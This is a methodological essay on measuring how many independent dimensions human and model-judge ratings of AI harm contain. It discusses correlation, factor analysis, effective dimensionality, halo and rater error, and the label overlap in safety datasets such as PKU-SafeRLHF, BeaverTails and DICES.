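# How many independent dimensions human judgments of AI harm contain

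## What is rated, and what counts as a dimension

Language models can write harmful responses, such as ones that insult a group of people, give out a private address or explain how to break into a bank account. Developers and researchers collect judgments of harm to test and train models. They usually want each response marked separately for toxicity, bias, deception, dangerous assistance and so on, but separate marks do not always carry separate information. If the mark for toxicity always matched the mark for bias, for example, the second mark would add no information to the first.

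A criterion is any property on which a response gets its own score, such as a harm category like privacy violation or a quality like helpfulness. A person who gives the scores is called an annotator or rater, and a language model that does so is called a model judge. A dimension, or factor, is an unobserved quantity that accounts for variation shared by several scores. The number of dimensions in a set of criteria is an empirical question, but the answer depends a good deal on how people record the judgments and what the analyst counts.

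### How harm judgments are collected

The simplest rating is a yes or a no. In *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), people and AI together labelled 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for 19 harm categories, including privacy violation, cybercrime and animal abuse. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has ratings from 104 people, after the removal of 19 careless raters. Each person judged the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot on 16 safety criteria, answering no, yes or unsure. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six AI models answered yes or no on six criteria. Only one criterion was safety itself; the others were refusal, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity.

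A mild insult and a death threat get the same label in a yes/no scheme, so some datasets also grade severity, which is how bad a harm is, regardless of its kind. Ji and colleagues use three levels. A person recovers from minor harm without outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs government or professional intervention, and severe harm needs national or international resources.

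Numerical scores are finer still. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They anchored 0 with a question about today's weather in Seattle and 100 with a question about trafficking children across borders. Each rater had to combine every kind of harm into one number, so the ratings are good evidence of how much people disagree, but they contain no separate criteria to compare.

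In a pairwise preference, the annotator sees two responses to the same request and picks one. For some pairs, Ji and colleagues asked annotators separately which response was more helpful and which was less harmful. They also collected single overall choices, in which the annotator had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness.

The usual route from such judgments into training is a reward model, a second model that developers fit to the judgments and then use to score new responses. For pairwise data, the standard recipe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a hidden reward R and sets

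P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))).

If response A's reward is 1 point higher than the other response's, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes fitting the model as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences matter, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a request changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ji and colleagues wanted a meaningful zero for harm, so they trained a separate "cost model" on the harmlessness comparisons and yes/no safety labels. It was meant to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

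A reward model of this kind outputs a single score that combines whatever considerations influenced the annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes the conventional design, in which a final layer converts the model's internal representation of a response into the score, and a newer design that writes a critique before scoring. A developer who wants to keep the criteria separate has to score each one and then choose or estimate weights for them. Estimated weights are less certain when the criteria are correlated.

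### From a table of scores to a few dimensions

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a model how to read a former partner's email, and the model gives working steps. An annotator scores the response from 0 to 10 on four criteria: 8 for privacy violation, 9 for cybercrime, 1 for insult, and 0 for discrimination. Finding out whether the criteria overlap requires scores for many responses, not just one, arranged in a table with one row per response.

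| Response (invented) | Privacy violation | Cybercrime | Insult | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps for reading a former partner's email | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| A private person's address, found in leaked data | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A fake login page for a bank | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A joke about a named colleague's accent | 1 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| An abusive message to a named teacher | 1 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
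| A lasagne recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation between two columns is a number from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the columns rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when there is no linear relation between them, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. A correlation matrix sets out the correlation of every column with every other:

| | Privacy violation | Cybercrime | Insult | Discrimination |
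|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 1 | 0.78 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| Cybercrime | 0.78 | 1 | −0.63 | −0.56 |
| Insult | −0.51 | −0.63 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Discrimination | −0.51 | −0.56 | 0.75 | 1 |

Two pairs of criteria stand out, one about intrusion and one about abuse. A reader can see this by eye with four criteria, but 19 criteria have 171 correlations, which need to be summarized.

Eigenvalues provide one way to count dimensions. A correlation matrix for k criteria has k eigenvalues, which add up to k. Each measures how much of the total variation lies along one weighted combination of the criteria, and these combinations are uncorrelated with each other. Here the largest eigenvalue is 2.87 out of 4. Its combination contrasts intrusion with abuse, and the other three combinations account for the remaining 1.13.

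Factor analysis proposes that a few unobserved factors produce the correlations that eigenvalues only describe, and that the remaining variation in each criterion is specific to that criterion. An analyst has to decide how many factors to keep, since even random numbers give some eigenvalues above 1 by chance. In parallel analysis, the analyst generates many random tables of the same size, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones of the same rank. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, did this for 134 AI models tested on eight safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They kept three factors because the third eigenvalue was larger than its random counterpart and the fourth was not. A variant of the procedure would have kept two, which suggests that such counts can depend on the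 method.

Item response theory, the method in their title, uses individual yes/no outcomes. The analyst assumes a hidden scale and places each thing being tested along it. Each question has a difficulty, the point on the scale where yes and no are equally likely, and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the probability of a yes changes around that point.

### The effective number of dimensions

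Sometimes one wants a single figure for how much a set of criteria overlaps, without a theory of causes. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, defines it as the number of uncorrelated dimensions that would produce the same overall pattern of covariation. One way to compute it from the eigenvalues λ is

effective number = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²).

If all k criteria are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the result is k. If all correlate perfectly, one eigenvalue equals k, the rest are 0, and the result is 1. Between these extremes, the result need not be a whole number.

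A shortcut makes the formula easier to grasp. The eigenvalues add up to k, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the correlation matrix. Suppose each pair of criteria has the same correlation r. The matrix then has k ones on its diagonal and k(k−1) entries of r elsewhere, so the effective number is k² / (k + k(k−1)r²), which simplifies to

k / (1 + (k−1)r²).

When every pair of four criteria has a correlation of r = 0.8, the eigenvalues are 3.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the effective number is 4/2.92, or about 1.4. At r = 0.3, the eigenvalues are 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7, and the effective number is 4/1.27, or about 3.1. The formula squares r, so weak correlations reduce the effective number only slightly, and a negative correlation reduces it as much as a positive one of the same size. The effective number for the invented table is 1.8.

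Del Giudice treats the effective number and the number of factors as answers to separate questions, and either can be larger. When four criteria all correlate at 0.3, one factor is enough to explain every correlation, but the effective number is 3.1 because most of the variation in each criterion is not shared with the others.

The count also includes random error. Reliability is the share of variation in a score that is not random error, and low reliability shrinks correlations. Suppose four criteria truly correlate at 0.8, but half the variation in each score is random error. The observed correlations fall to 0.4 and the effective number rises from 1.4 to 2.7, so careless raters can make a harm taxonomy seem to have more dimensions than it does. Yes/no coding has a similar effect. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) applied the formula to pass/fail results on AI benchmarks and found that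 correcting for the coding roughly halved the counts. The paper calls the effective number a screening statistic and not a literal factor count, which seems right. Small samples, by contrast, make the count too low.

Another version of the formula uses Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the variation is spread across the eigenvalues. It gives 1.8 and 3.6 in the two worked cases, while the version with squares gives 1.4 and 3.1, so counts from different formulas are not comparable. *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies* (2026) prefers the entropy version because it gives smaller components more weight. Del Giudice recommends the entropy version for general use and the version with squares as a cautious lower estimate.

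### What the rows are

All of these statistics depend on which rows were scored as well as on the criteria. For example, adding six more harmless recipes to the invented table, with zeros throughout, raises the effective number from 1.8 to 2.3, even though the criteria and the existing scores stay the same.

A larger change is to make the rows represent something different. If each row is a response, a correlation between privacy violation and insult means that the two harms tend to occur in the same text, or that raters score them as if they did, for instance because an overall bad impression affects every score. If each row is a rater's average score on each criterion, the same correlation means that people who are strict about privacy are also strict about insults. If each row is an AI model, it means that models that leak private data also tend to produce insults, perhaps because developers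 who train against one fault also train against the other. Any of these correlations could hold without the others. For example, raters who are strict about privacy could also be strict about insults even if no response contained both harms.

The dataset from Aroyo and colleagues can serve two of these purposes. Averaging over raters gives 350 rows, one per conversation, while averaging over conversations gives 104 rows, one per person. Both tables have the same 16 columns, but factor analyses of the two won't necessarily produce the same factors. Using all 36,400 conversation-and-rater combinations as rows mixes differences between conversations with differences between raters. Neither table can show how AI models differ, because all the conversations involved the same chatbot.

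Psychologists have long faced this problem. Raymond Cattell pictured psychological data as a three-dimensional box, of which a flat table is only one slice, and *On Standardized Measurement in Behavioral Science* returns to this picture. Factor analysis across many people can give a different structure from factor analysis of one person measured repeatedly, according to *Applying P-Technique Factor Analysis to Explore Person-Specific Models of Readiness-to-Exercise*. Even the sign of a correlation can differ depending on whether it is measured across people or within one person. Faster people are often more accurate, but any one person becomes less accurate when hurrying. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* uses this example to separate the two kinds of question.

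The same thing happens when the rows are AI models. Sha and Zhao found that a mathematics benchmark and a reasoning benchmark had a correlation of −0.64 among 188 selected models but about +0.5 across all 4,576. They attribute the reversal to model size. The count also depends on who answers the questions. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) had two language models answer 15 questions from a European social survey in the role of each respondent. The effective number was 9.67 for the real people and 5.03 and 5.31 for the two models' imitations. A count from model judges is therefore weak evidence about human judgment, even when the questions are identical.

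### Redundant in the data, different in practice

Distinct harms can form a single dimension when their ratings vary together, so a low count of dimensions does not mean that there are few kinds of harm. Suppose that in some dataset every response that helps with cybercrime also exposes private data, to exactly the same degree. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, and an analyst who deletes one loses no statistical information about that dataset. But the people whose data leaked need a warning and new passwords, while a bank impersonated by a fake page needs the page taken down. A regulator may also have authority over only one of the two harms.

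Dropping a criterion as redundant also carries a practical risk, because the perfect correlation is known to hold only for past responses. If a developer then trains the model to refuse hacking requests, the model may still give out home addresses, and a team that had dropped the privacy column would have no score to show it. It is also fairly common for two uncorrelated criteria to be redundant to a moderator whose only available action, for either one, is to block the response.

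## Why separate harm labels come out correlated or uncorrelated

Two harm labels can correlate because the harms occur in the same responses, because the category definitions overlap, or because annotators let one judgment influence another. Any of these can produce the same coefficient. A weak correlation is just as ambiguous, since careless rating, rare labels and selective sampling can hide a strong connection.

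Psychologists studying supervisors' ratings of employees met this problem long before anyone rated AI responses. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles and found four different measures of halo, the correlation between ratings that comes from a rater's overall impression. For one measure, analysts ran a factor analysis and took a small number of factors as a sign of strong halo. Someone studying AI harm could take the same result as a sign that harm has few dimensions. A single table of scores doesn't contain enough information to choose between these readings.

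### What raises correlations

Some labels are correlated because the harms themselves occur together. For example, instructions for reading a former partner's email help someone invade that person's privacy and commit a computer crime, so even better annotators would mark both harms.

When two harm labels have overlapping definitions, the overlap creates some correlation between them. For example, if a taxonomy counts threats to publish private photographs as both harassment and privacy violation, every such threat gets both labels. Assigning these threats to only one category would remove that part of the correlation without changing any responses.

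Severity can also make scores on different criteria correlate. A vague hint about getting into someone's account might score 2 for both cybercrime and privacy violation, while a full set of commands scores 9 for both. This correlation reflects a real difference between the responses, which independent annotators may well agree on, but the two scores partly repeat one judgment about how bad the response is. Yes/no labels can correlate for the same reason if annotators mark a category only when the harm seems serious enough.

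Halo, by contrast, comes from the rater. The psychologist E. L. Thorndike described it in 1920, after finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recounts that Thorndike thought this unreasonably high. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) lists three ways halo can arise: a general impression may affect every score, one striking feature may dominate the rater's view, or the rater may fail to tell the criteria apart. An annotator might find a response repellent and raise all its scores, see a slur and pay little attention to anything else, or, when tired, treat deception and manipulation as the same thing.

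Even the layout of the rating form can affect how strongly labels correlate. Saal and colleagues cite a 1949 finding that correlations between traits varied with the physical distance between them on the page. They also relay a distinction between weak halo effects, where an overall impression only helps the rater settle unclear cases, and strong ones, where it changes scores that the evidence was sufficient to settle. Only an experiment can demonstrate a strong halo effect.

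*Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater* (Murphy and Anhalt, 1992) found that raters do not have a fixed amount of halo, so an analyst cannot measure it once for each annotator and subtract it. In this laboratory study, raters' halo errors on one set of behaviors hardly predicted their errors on another, with an average stability coefficient of 0.20. The coefficient was 0.18 when the people being rated also changed.

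### Real and illusory halo

Psychologists often call the correlation present in the material real or true halo, and the correlation that raters add illusory halo. An observed correlation normally includes both. Here, "halo" without an adjective means illusory halo, but usage varies, and Balzer and Sulsky (1992) concluded in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research* that the field had no agreed definition.

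Real correlations and halo error are hard to separate once the ratings have been collected. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* had people rate sets of videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the rated qualities were really correlated. The real correlations had only a small effect on the observed ones, and only extreme differences between the tapes produced a reliable difference in the ratings. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found no relation between the size of the real correlations and the size of the raters' halo error, so knowing one does not help to estimate the other.

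One way to correct for halo is to collect an overall rating and statistically remove its influence from each specific score. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) criticizes a method of this kind because it inevitably removes some real variation too. Suppose each pair of four criteria truly correlates at 0.6, entirely because of severity, and the annotators have no halo. If their overall rating tracks severity perfectly, removing its influence reduces every correlation to 0. The effective number of dimensions then rises from 1.9 to 4 solely because of the correction.

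Removing halo, even when it is illusory, can make scores less accurate. Suppose the true levels of privacy violation and cybercrime correlate at 0.8, and random error accounts for half the variation in an annotator's impression of each. If the annotator scores them separately, each score correlates with the truth at 0.71. If the annotator averages the two impressions and enters the average for both, the correlation rises to 0.76, because averaging cancels some of the error. Both scores are more accurate, but they are now identical, so the effective number of dimensions is 1. The true number is 1.2, and separate scoring would have given 1.7. A developer who only wants to filter out bad responses might accept this halo, but a researcher counting dimensions could not.

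Evidence from interviews suggests that overall impressions can carry information. At a medical school in Hamburg, raters scored 196 applicants within 30 seconds of their entering the room and again after a five-minute task. Klusmann, Knorr and Hampe (2022), in *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, found that the two scores correlated at 0.49, and it made no difference whether the same rater had given both. Each score weakly predicted performance in communication exams 18 months later, and neither improved on the other's prediction. This is only modest support, but first impressions predicted exam performance about as well as the task scores did.

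*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using halo indices as outcome measures in applied research, because they don't separate real from illusory halo and the harm done by halo is often unclear. Similarly, *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations* concluded that measures of rater "error" are not always meaningful measures of inaccuracy. *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* (Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones, 2005) found that a strong common factor remained in ratings of employees after halo was removed.

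### What lowers correlations

Random error shrinks correlations because a slip on one score has no connection with a slip on another. The size of the reduction depends on both reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

If the true correlation between two criteria is 0.9 and each has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.45. For 19 criteria that all truly correlate at 0.9, this drop raises the effective number of dimensions from 1.2 to 4.1. A reliability of 0.5 is realistic for human ratings. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found an average reliability of 0.52 between supervisors rating overall job performance.

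Halo and random error can offset each other. Suppose two harms truly correlate at 0.6, halo raises the correlation between an annotator's impressions to 0.8, and half the variation in each recorded score is random. The observed correlation is then 0.4, below the true value despite the halo. Several studies had found this pattern, an apparent "negative halo." *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* reanalyzed data from two of them and supported a similar explanation, that positive halo occurs together with inaccurate rating.

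Yes/no labels have another limit. Suppose that, out of 1,000 responses, 20 explain how to make a weapon and 200 help with something illegal, and that all 20 weapon responses are among the 200. The overlap could not be greater, but 180 illegal responses have no weapon label, and these mismatches hold the correlation down. If the rarer label has prevalence p and the commoner one has prevalence q, the highest possible correlation is

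√[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))].

When the weapon label applies to 2% of responses and the other label to 20%, the correlation between them can be at most about 0.29. It reaches that value when every response with the weapon label also has the other label, but an analyst who expected a maximum of 1 would call it weak. The lowest possible correlation, when no response has both labels, is −0.07.

The highest correlation two labels can reach depends on the difference in their prevalence. Two labels that each apply to 2% of responses can correlate perfectly if they apply to the same ones. When labels are rare, though, a few decisions can change the correlation. If two labels each apply to 20 responses in 1,000 and share 10 of them, the correlation is 0.49. If they share 12, it is 0.59.

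Reducing a graded judgment to yes or no loses information even when both labels are equally common. If two underlying severities follow bell curves and correlate at 0.9, and annotators answer yes for the upper half of each, the labels correlate at only 0.71. An analyst can estimate the underlying correlation with a tetrachoric correlation, which assumes the bell curves. That assumption is doubtful for a harm that is absent from most responses.

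Sampling can do more than any of this. A team may gather examples one category at a time, say 1,000 of fraud and then 1,000 of animal abuse, and give each example only the label it was looking for. Suppose there are 19 categories, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, every item has exactly one label, and all the labels are equally common. Each label then has a prevalence of 1/19, and the correlation takes three steps:

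- The covariance of two labels is the share of items with both, minus the product of their prevalences: 0 − (1/19 × 1/19) = −1/361.
- The variance of each label is 1/19 × 18/19 = 18/361.
- The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, which is −1/18, or about −0.06.

With k = 19 and r = −1/18, the shortcut for the effective number gives

19 / (1 + 18 × 1/324) = 19 / (1 + 1/18) = 18.

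The result is 18 and not 19 because every item's labels add up to 1, so an item that lacks 18 of the labels must have the remaining one. One combination of labels therefore never varies and has an eigenvalue of 0. The other 18 eigenvalues all equal 19/18.

This calculation doesn't depend on what annotators think. They might consider insult and discrimination nearly the same thing, or judge every item by a single feeling of disgust, and the count would still be 18 as long as each item gets exactly one label and every category has the same number of items. With k categories, the count is k − 1. Adding harmless items until they make up half the dataset raises the count from 18 to only about 18.8.

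Less extreme selection can also distort correlations. Suppose two harms are independent and each occurs in 10% of responses, and a team keeps only the responses with at least one of them. Out of every 100 responses, 19 remain on average: 9 with only the first harm, 9 with only the second and 1 with both. Among these, the correlation is −0.9, because a response without one harm must contain the other. With only two categories, this reduces the effective number to 1.1. With many categories, as in the example of 19 categories, each negative correlation is small and the effective number stays close to its maximum.

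### Comparing raters to isolate halo

Thorndike could only compare a correlation with common sense. Campbell and Fiske argued that a clear demonstration needs several traits and several methods, so they proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, in which researchers measure every trait by every method. For AI harm, the traits are the criteria, and different annotators can serve as the methods.

Suppose that two annotators each score many responses for privacy violation and insult, and later score them all again. The correlations might look like this:

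| Invented correlations | Same criterion | Different criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Same annotator | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Different annotators | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Privacy and insult scores correlate at 0.55 when the same person gives both, and at 0.25 when different people give them. The criteria and responses are the same in both cases, so the difference of 0.30 comes from having the same person give both scores. Campbell and Fiske make this comparison in a synthetic example, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.22, and add that it assumes comparable reliabilities.

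The 0.25 underestimates the true correlation because random error and disagreement between annotators lower it. Dividing it by 0.50, the correlation between two annotators on the same criterion, corrects for this and gives 0.5. The same correction doesn't work for the 0.55, because halo contributes to the 0.55 but not to the 0.50. It would give 1.1, which is impossible for a correlation. For four criteria with these correlations, the effective number of dimensions is 2.1 from one annotator's scores, 3.4 from the raw correlations between annotators, and 2.3 after the correction.

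Campbell and Fiske also wanted scores for the same trait from different methods to correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. The invented annotators fail this test because the first correlation is 0.50 and the second is 0.55. Much of the real data Campbell and Fiske examined also failed. In a 1934 study, for example, students rated each other's courtesy and honesty. The two ratings correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as their reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.80, but they had almost no relation to scores on a word-association test of the same traits.

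Another of their examples shows that a single method can suggest a dimension that isn't there. In interviews, people's attitudes toward their father and their boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like a general attitude toward authority. The researchers also measured both attitudes with a checklist of traits. The interview and checklist measures of attitude toward the boss correlated at −0.10, so the two methods were not measuring a common attitude.

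Strong method effects still turn up in recent work. Carneiro, Costa and Leal (2023), in *Construct-related validity of the strengths and difficulties questionnaires*, compared Portuguese children's self-ratings with ratings by their parents and teachers. In a version with three scales, who gave the rating accounted for more variation than the trait did on all three scales for parents, two for children and one for teachers.

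Campbell and Fiske's original comparisons are rough because they use raw correlations, which mix relations between traits with random error. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) use several questions for each combination of trait and method, estimate the correlations without the error, and then apply Campbell and Fiske's tests. They don't rely on the most complete statistical model of the design, because it often fails to reach a usable solution even on simulated data built to fit it. They also warn against treating every method difference as noise. An annotator may rate both privacy violations and insults harshly because they have experienced both, and an analyst who subtracts the resulting correlation as a halo effect also removes that annotator's viewpoint.

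The design has a more serious weakness when annotators share a bias. If everyone reacts to the same slur by raising every score, the correlations between annotators also contain halo. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla, 2026) describes a study of ten nursing homes in which independent raters agreed with each other even though their ratings showed leniency and halo. Using different kinds of rater may help, but only if they don't all have the same bias.

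A simpler design gives each annotator only one criterion. In *Differentiation of Illusory and True Halo in Writing Scores*, Lai, Wolfe and Vickers had four groups of raters score essays on one criterion each and another group score them on several. They found evidence of illusory halo in the group that scored several. The design costs more because more people have to read every response, and it doesn't remove halo that all the raters share.

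Eckes and Jin tried to detect halo in ordinary rating data with a statistical model that identifies raters who give similar scores across criteria even where other raters find some criteria much harder to satisfy than others. The model flagged three of 12 raters in one set of language exams as possible cases, but it fitted the data no better than a model without halo. It also has difficulty detecting halo when the criteria are about equally hard, because a careful rater would then give similar scores too.

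These comparisons between raters cannot show whether harm labels correlate because the harms really occur together, because the definitions overlap, or because the labels reflect the same underlying severity. Independent annotators can agree in all three cases. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing the responses or the definitions.

| Cause | Usual effect on the estimated number of dimensions | Design that exposes it |
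|---|---|---|
| Harms that really occur together | Lowers it | Write responses that vary each harm separately |
| Overlapping definitions | Lowers it | Rewrite the definitions so that no passage counts twice, then relabel the same responses |
| Shared severity judgment | Lowers it | Write mild and severe versions of each kind of harm |
| Halo | Lowers it | Compare same-rater with different-rater correlations, or give each rater one criterion |
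| Random error | Raises it | Collect repeated or independent ratings and correct for reliability |
| Yes/no labels with unequal prevalence | Raises it | Compare each correlation with its cap, or collect graded scores |
| Sampling one category at a time | Raises it to about the number of categories | Score a random sample of responses on every category |

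## Overlap between categories in labelled safety datasets

Most correlations among the 19 harm categories in PKU-SafeRLHF are low or negative, which Ji and colleagues took as evidence that their scheme distinguishes effectively between kinds of harm. But they also found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime, and clear associations between insults and discrimination and between privacy violation and cybercrime.

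For a rough calculation, suppose the three associated pairs each correlate at 0.55. If the other 168 correlations are zero, the effective number of dimensions is 17.3. If each of them is either 0.1 or -0.1, it is 14.9. Either figure would mean that most of the 19 labels carry information of their own. But the way the team collected the prompts would make the number high even if annotators saw little difference between the categories.

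### Prompts written for one category at a time

Ji and colleagues prepared safety guidelines and 30 example prompts for each harm category. Language models then wrote new prompts for each category separately, producing 77.6% of all the prompts. A prompt designed to elicit animal abuse rarely leads to a response about insider trading, so the two labels rarely occur together, even if annotators think the harms are similar. In the earlier example, where each item had exactly one label, this lack of overlap alone made the effective number 18.

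In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators could give a response several labels. In one example, a user whose company faces a government lawsuit asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, and the response suggests using an intermediary. The response has labels for privacy violation, economic crime and white-collar crime.

The high correlations are more informative than the low ones because they arose despite the sampling. Suppose each category has the same number of prompts, every response is harmful, and the two crime labels appear only on responses to prompts written for one of the two crimes. The correlation would then reach 0.55 only if annotators gave both crime labels to about 41% of those responses.

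Ji and colleagues attribute the high correlations to real-world overlap, but the definitions probably contribute too. Economic crime covers illegal acts for economic or professional benefit, and white-collar crime covers abuse of professional power for personal gain, such as embezzlement and bribery. Almost any embezzlement seems to meet both definitions. Similarly, privacy violation includes unauthorized access to personal information, and cybercrime includes data breaches.

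The size of a negative correlation between two labels depends partly on how common they are. Two labels that never occur together correlate at −0.25 if each applies to 20% of items, but at only −0.01 if each applies to 1%. The strong negative correlation that Ji and colleagues mention between mental manipulation and cybercrime therefore doesn't make the two harms opposites.

The labelling instructions also affect the correlations, because they let annotators leave out a category if its harm was much milder than the others. For example, if a response involves serious violence and physical harm but only minor psychological harm and economic crime, the guidelines tell annotators to mark just the first two. This removes some overlap that annotators noticed. Annotators also saw labels and an analysis from GPT-4 before they decided. If GPT-4 tended to assign the insult and discrimination labels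 together, it could have raised the correlation between them for every annotator, and comparing annotators would not reveal the effect.

The severity levels also cannot show whether one kind of harm gets worse as another does, because each response has a single severity level for all its harms. Ji and colleagues report that they found it hard to identify independent categories, and that they saw a trade-off between dividing harm finely and keeping the categories independent. Their correlations are decent evidence that the scheme separates kinds of request, but weak evidence about how many dimensions human judgments contain.

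### A comparison with BeaverTails

An earlier dataset from the same research group used prompts that already existed. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, took opening questions from collections of attempts to provoke chatbots, and had a small language model answer them. Crowdworkers gave 333,963 sets of labels to 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs, so a typical pair had labels from more than three people. They used 14 categories:

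- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination, stereotypes and injustice
- violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement
- financial crime, property crime and theft
- privacy violation
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- non-violent unethical behavior
- sexual content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organized crime
- self-harm
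- animal abuse
- child abuse

The correlation between hate speech and discrimination was 0.408, and Ji and colleagues describe the correlations among some categories as moderate. Others were negligible. For example, animal abuse was not correlated with misinformation, possibly because both were rare in the data.

Violence was notably associated with non-violent unethical behavior because the violence category also covers incitement and help with crimes, which may not involve physical force. The annotation guidelines also list money laundering under both financial crime and organized crime, and rape under both violence and sexual content. An annotator who followed them exactly would produce some correlation between these categories even without a halo effect.

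BeaverTails suggests that low correlations don't come only from writing prompts for each category. Topic could still have an effect, because the prompts average fewer than 14 words and a question that short usually asks about one thing. Several people labelled each pair, so the data might also allow a comparison between labels from the same annotator and labels from different ones. No outside reanalysis of the correlations seems to have appeared.

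Even overlapping categories can help annotators. At first, the BeaverTails crowdworkers judged safety and ranked the responses in one step, and they often disagreed with the researchers about what counted as harmless. The researchers then had them check each response against the 14 harm categories before ranking, and agreement in quality-control tests rose by about 15%. The categories may have worked as a checklist, which can be useful even if some items repeat information from others.

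The number of labels on a response was a poor guide to how harmful it was. Ji and colleagues found that a response with several labels was not necessarily worse than a response with one. They also trained language models against three different harm scores, and GPT-4 compared the results with the original model:

| Harm score used in training | Share of comparisons won on harmlessness |
|---|---|
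| Mean of 14 category classifiers | 59% |
| Highest of the 14 classifiers | 65% |
| Cost model fitted to human rankings and safety labels | 83% |

When scores are averaged across the 14 categories, a response that certainly belongs to only one scores 1/14, however dangerous it is. If it also fits a second category with a similar definition, its score doubles. Ji and colleagues suggest that uneven correlations among the categories may explain why the mean did worse than the maximum. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, but it shows that using a count of labels to measure harm has a practical drawback.

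### Overlap that dataset builders remove

Some datasets have little overlap because their builders removed it. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a collection drawn from nine safety datasets, in which the researchers merged categories that often occurred together, including hate speech and discrimination. Correlations among the remaining 15 categories would therefore exclude the pair that had the 0.408 correlation in BeaverTails. *PL-Guard* (2025), a Polish safety benchmark, allows only one category per item because a classifier had given 99% of items a single category, so its labels cannot show any overlap.

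*Lost in Localization* (2025) presents RabakBench, a multilingual benchmark that lets categories overlap, and describes those categories as largely independent. The strongest overlap was between physical violence and the more serious of two levels of hate, partly because that level is defined to include violence against protected groups. Misconduct overlapped moderately with insults, sexual content and physical violence, and its definition is broad enough to include much of each. Self-harm and the less serious level of hate overlapped least with other categories.

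### When one "yes" makes a conversation unsafe

DICES is better suited to studying overlap, because every rater answered all 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot on many topics. Aroyo and colleagues put the questions into five groups: eight on harmful content, four on unfair bias, one on misinformation, one on political affiliation and two on policy violations such as endorsing a brand. A second set of 990 conversations has 24 questions in the same five groups, but each rater saw only some of the conversations.

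Aroyo and colleagues combined each rater's answers about a conversation into one overall rating. The rating was unsafe if any answer was "yes", unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if every answer was "no". Of the 36,400 overall ratings in the smaller set, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

This rule makes sense for deciding whether to block a response, because one serious harm is reason enough. But it discards most of the information in the separate answers. Even counting only yes and no answers, 16 questions allow 65,536 patterns, and all but one produce the same overall rating. A rater's overall rating is the same whether they object only to a brand endorsement or report hatred, medical danger and misinformation.

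The overall ratings therefore give almost no information about the number of dimensions. If the 16 answers are independent and each has a 2.5% chance of being "yes", about 33% of ratings will be unsafe. The figure is also 33% if all 16 answers always match and each has a 33% chance of being "yes". The effective number of dimensions is 16 in the first case and 1 in the second.

Under this rule, the result also depends on the number of questions. If raters have a 1% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, independently of the others, they will call 15% of harmless conversations unsafe with 16 questions and 21% with 24. Splitting a harm into finer categories can therefore make a chatbot look less safe even if its responses stay the same.

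Combining raters' answers into an overall rating can also suggest agreement among people who object to different things. If 30 of 100 raters object to a conversation only because of bias and another 30 only because of misinformation, a majority of 60 call it unsafe, even though 70 answered "no" on bias and 70 answered "no" on misinformation.

The separate answers are public, but nobody appears to have published the correlations among them. Aroyo and colleagues concentrate on the overall ratings. *GRASP* (2023), a study of disagreement within and between groups of raters, does the same and reduces each rater's 16 answers to one. A reanalysis could estimate halo by comparing separate answers from the same rater with those from different raters.

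### Subtypes of toxic comments

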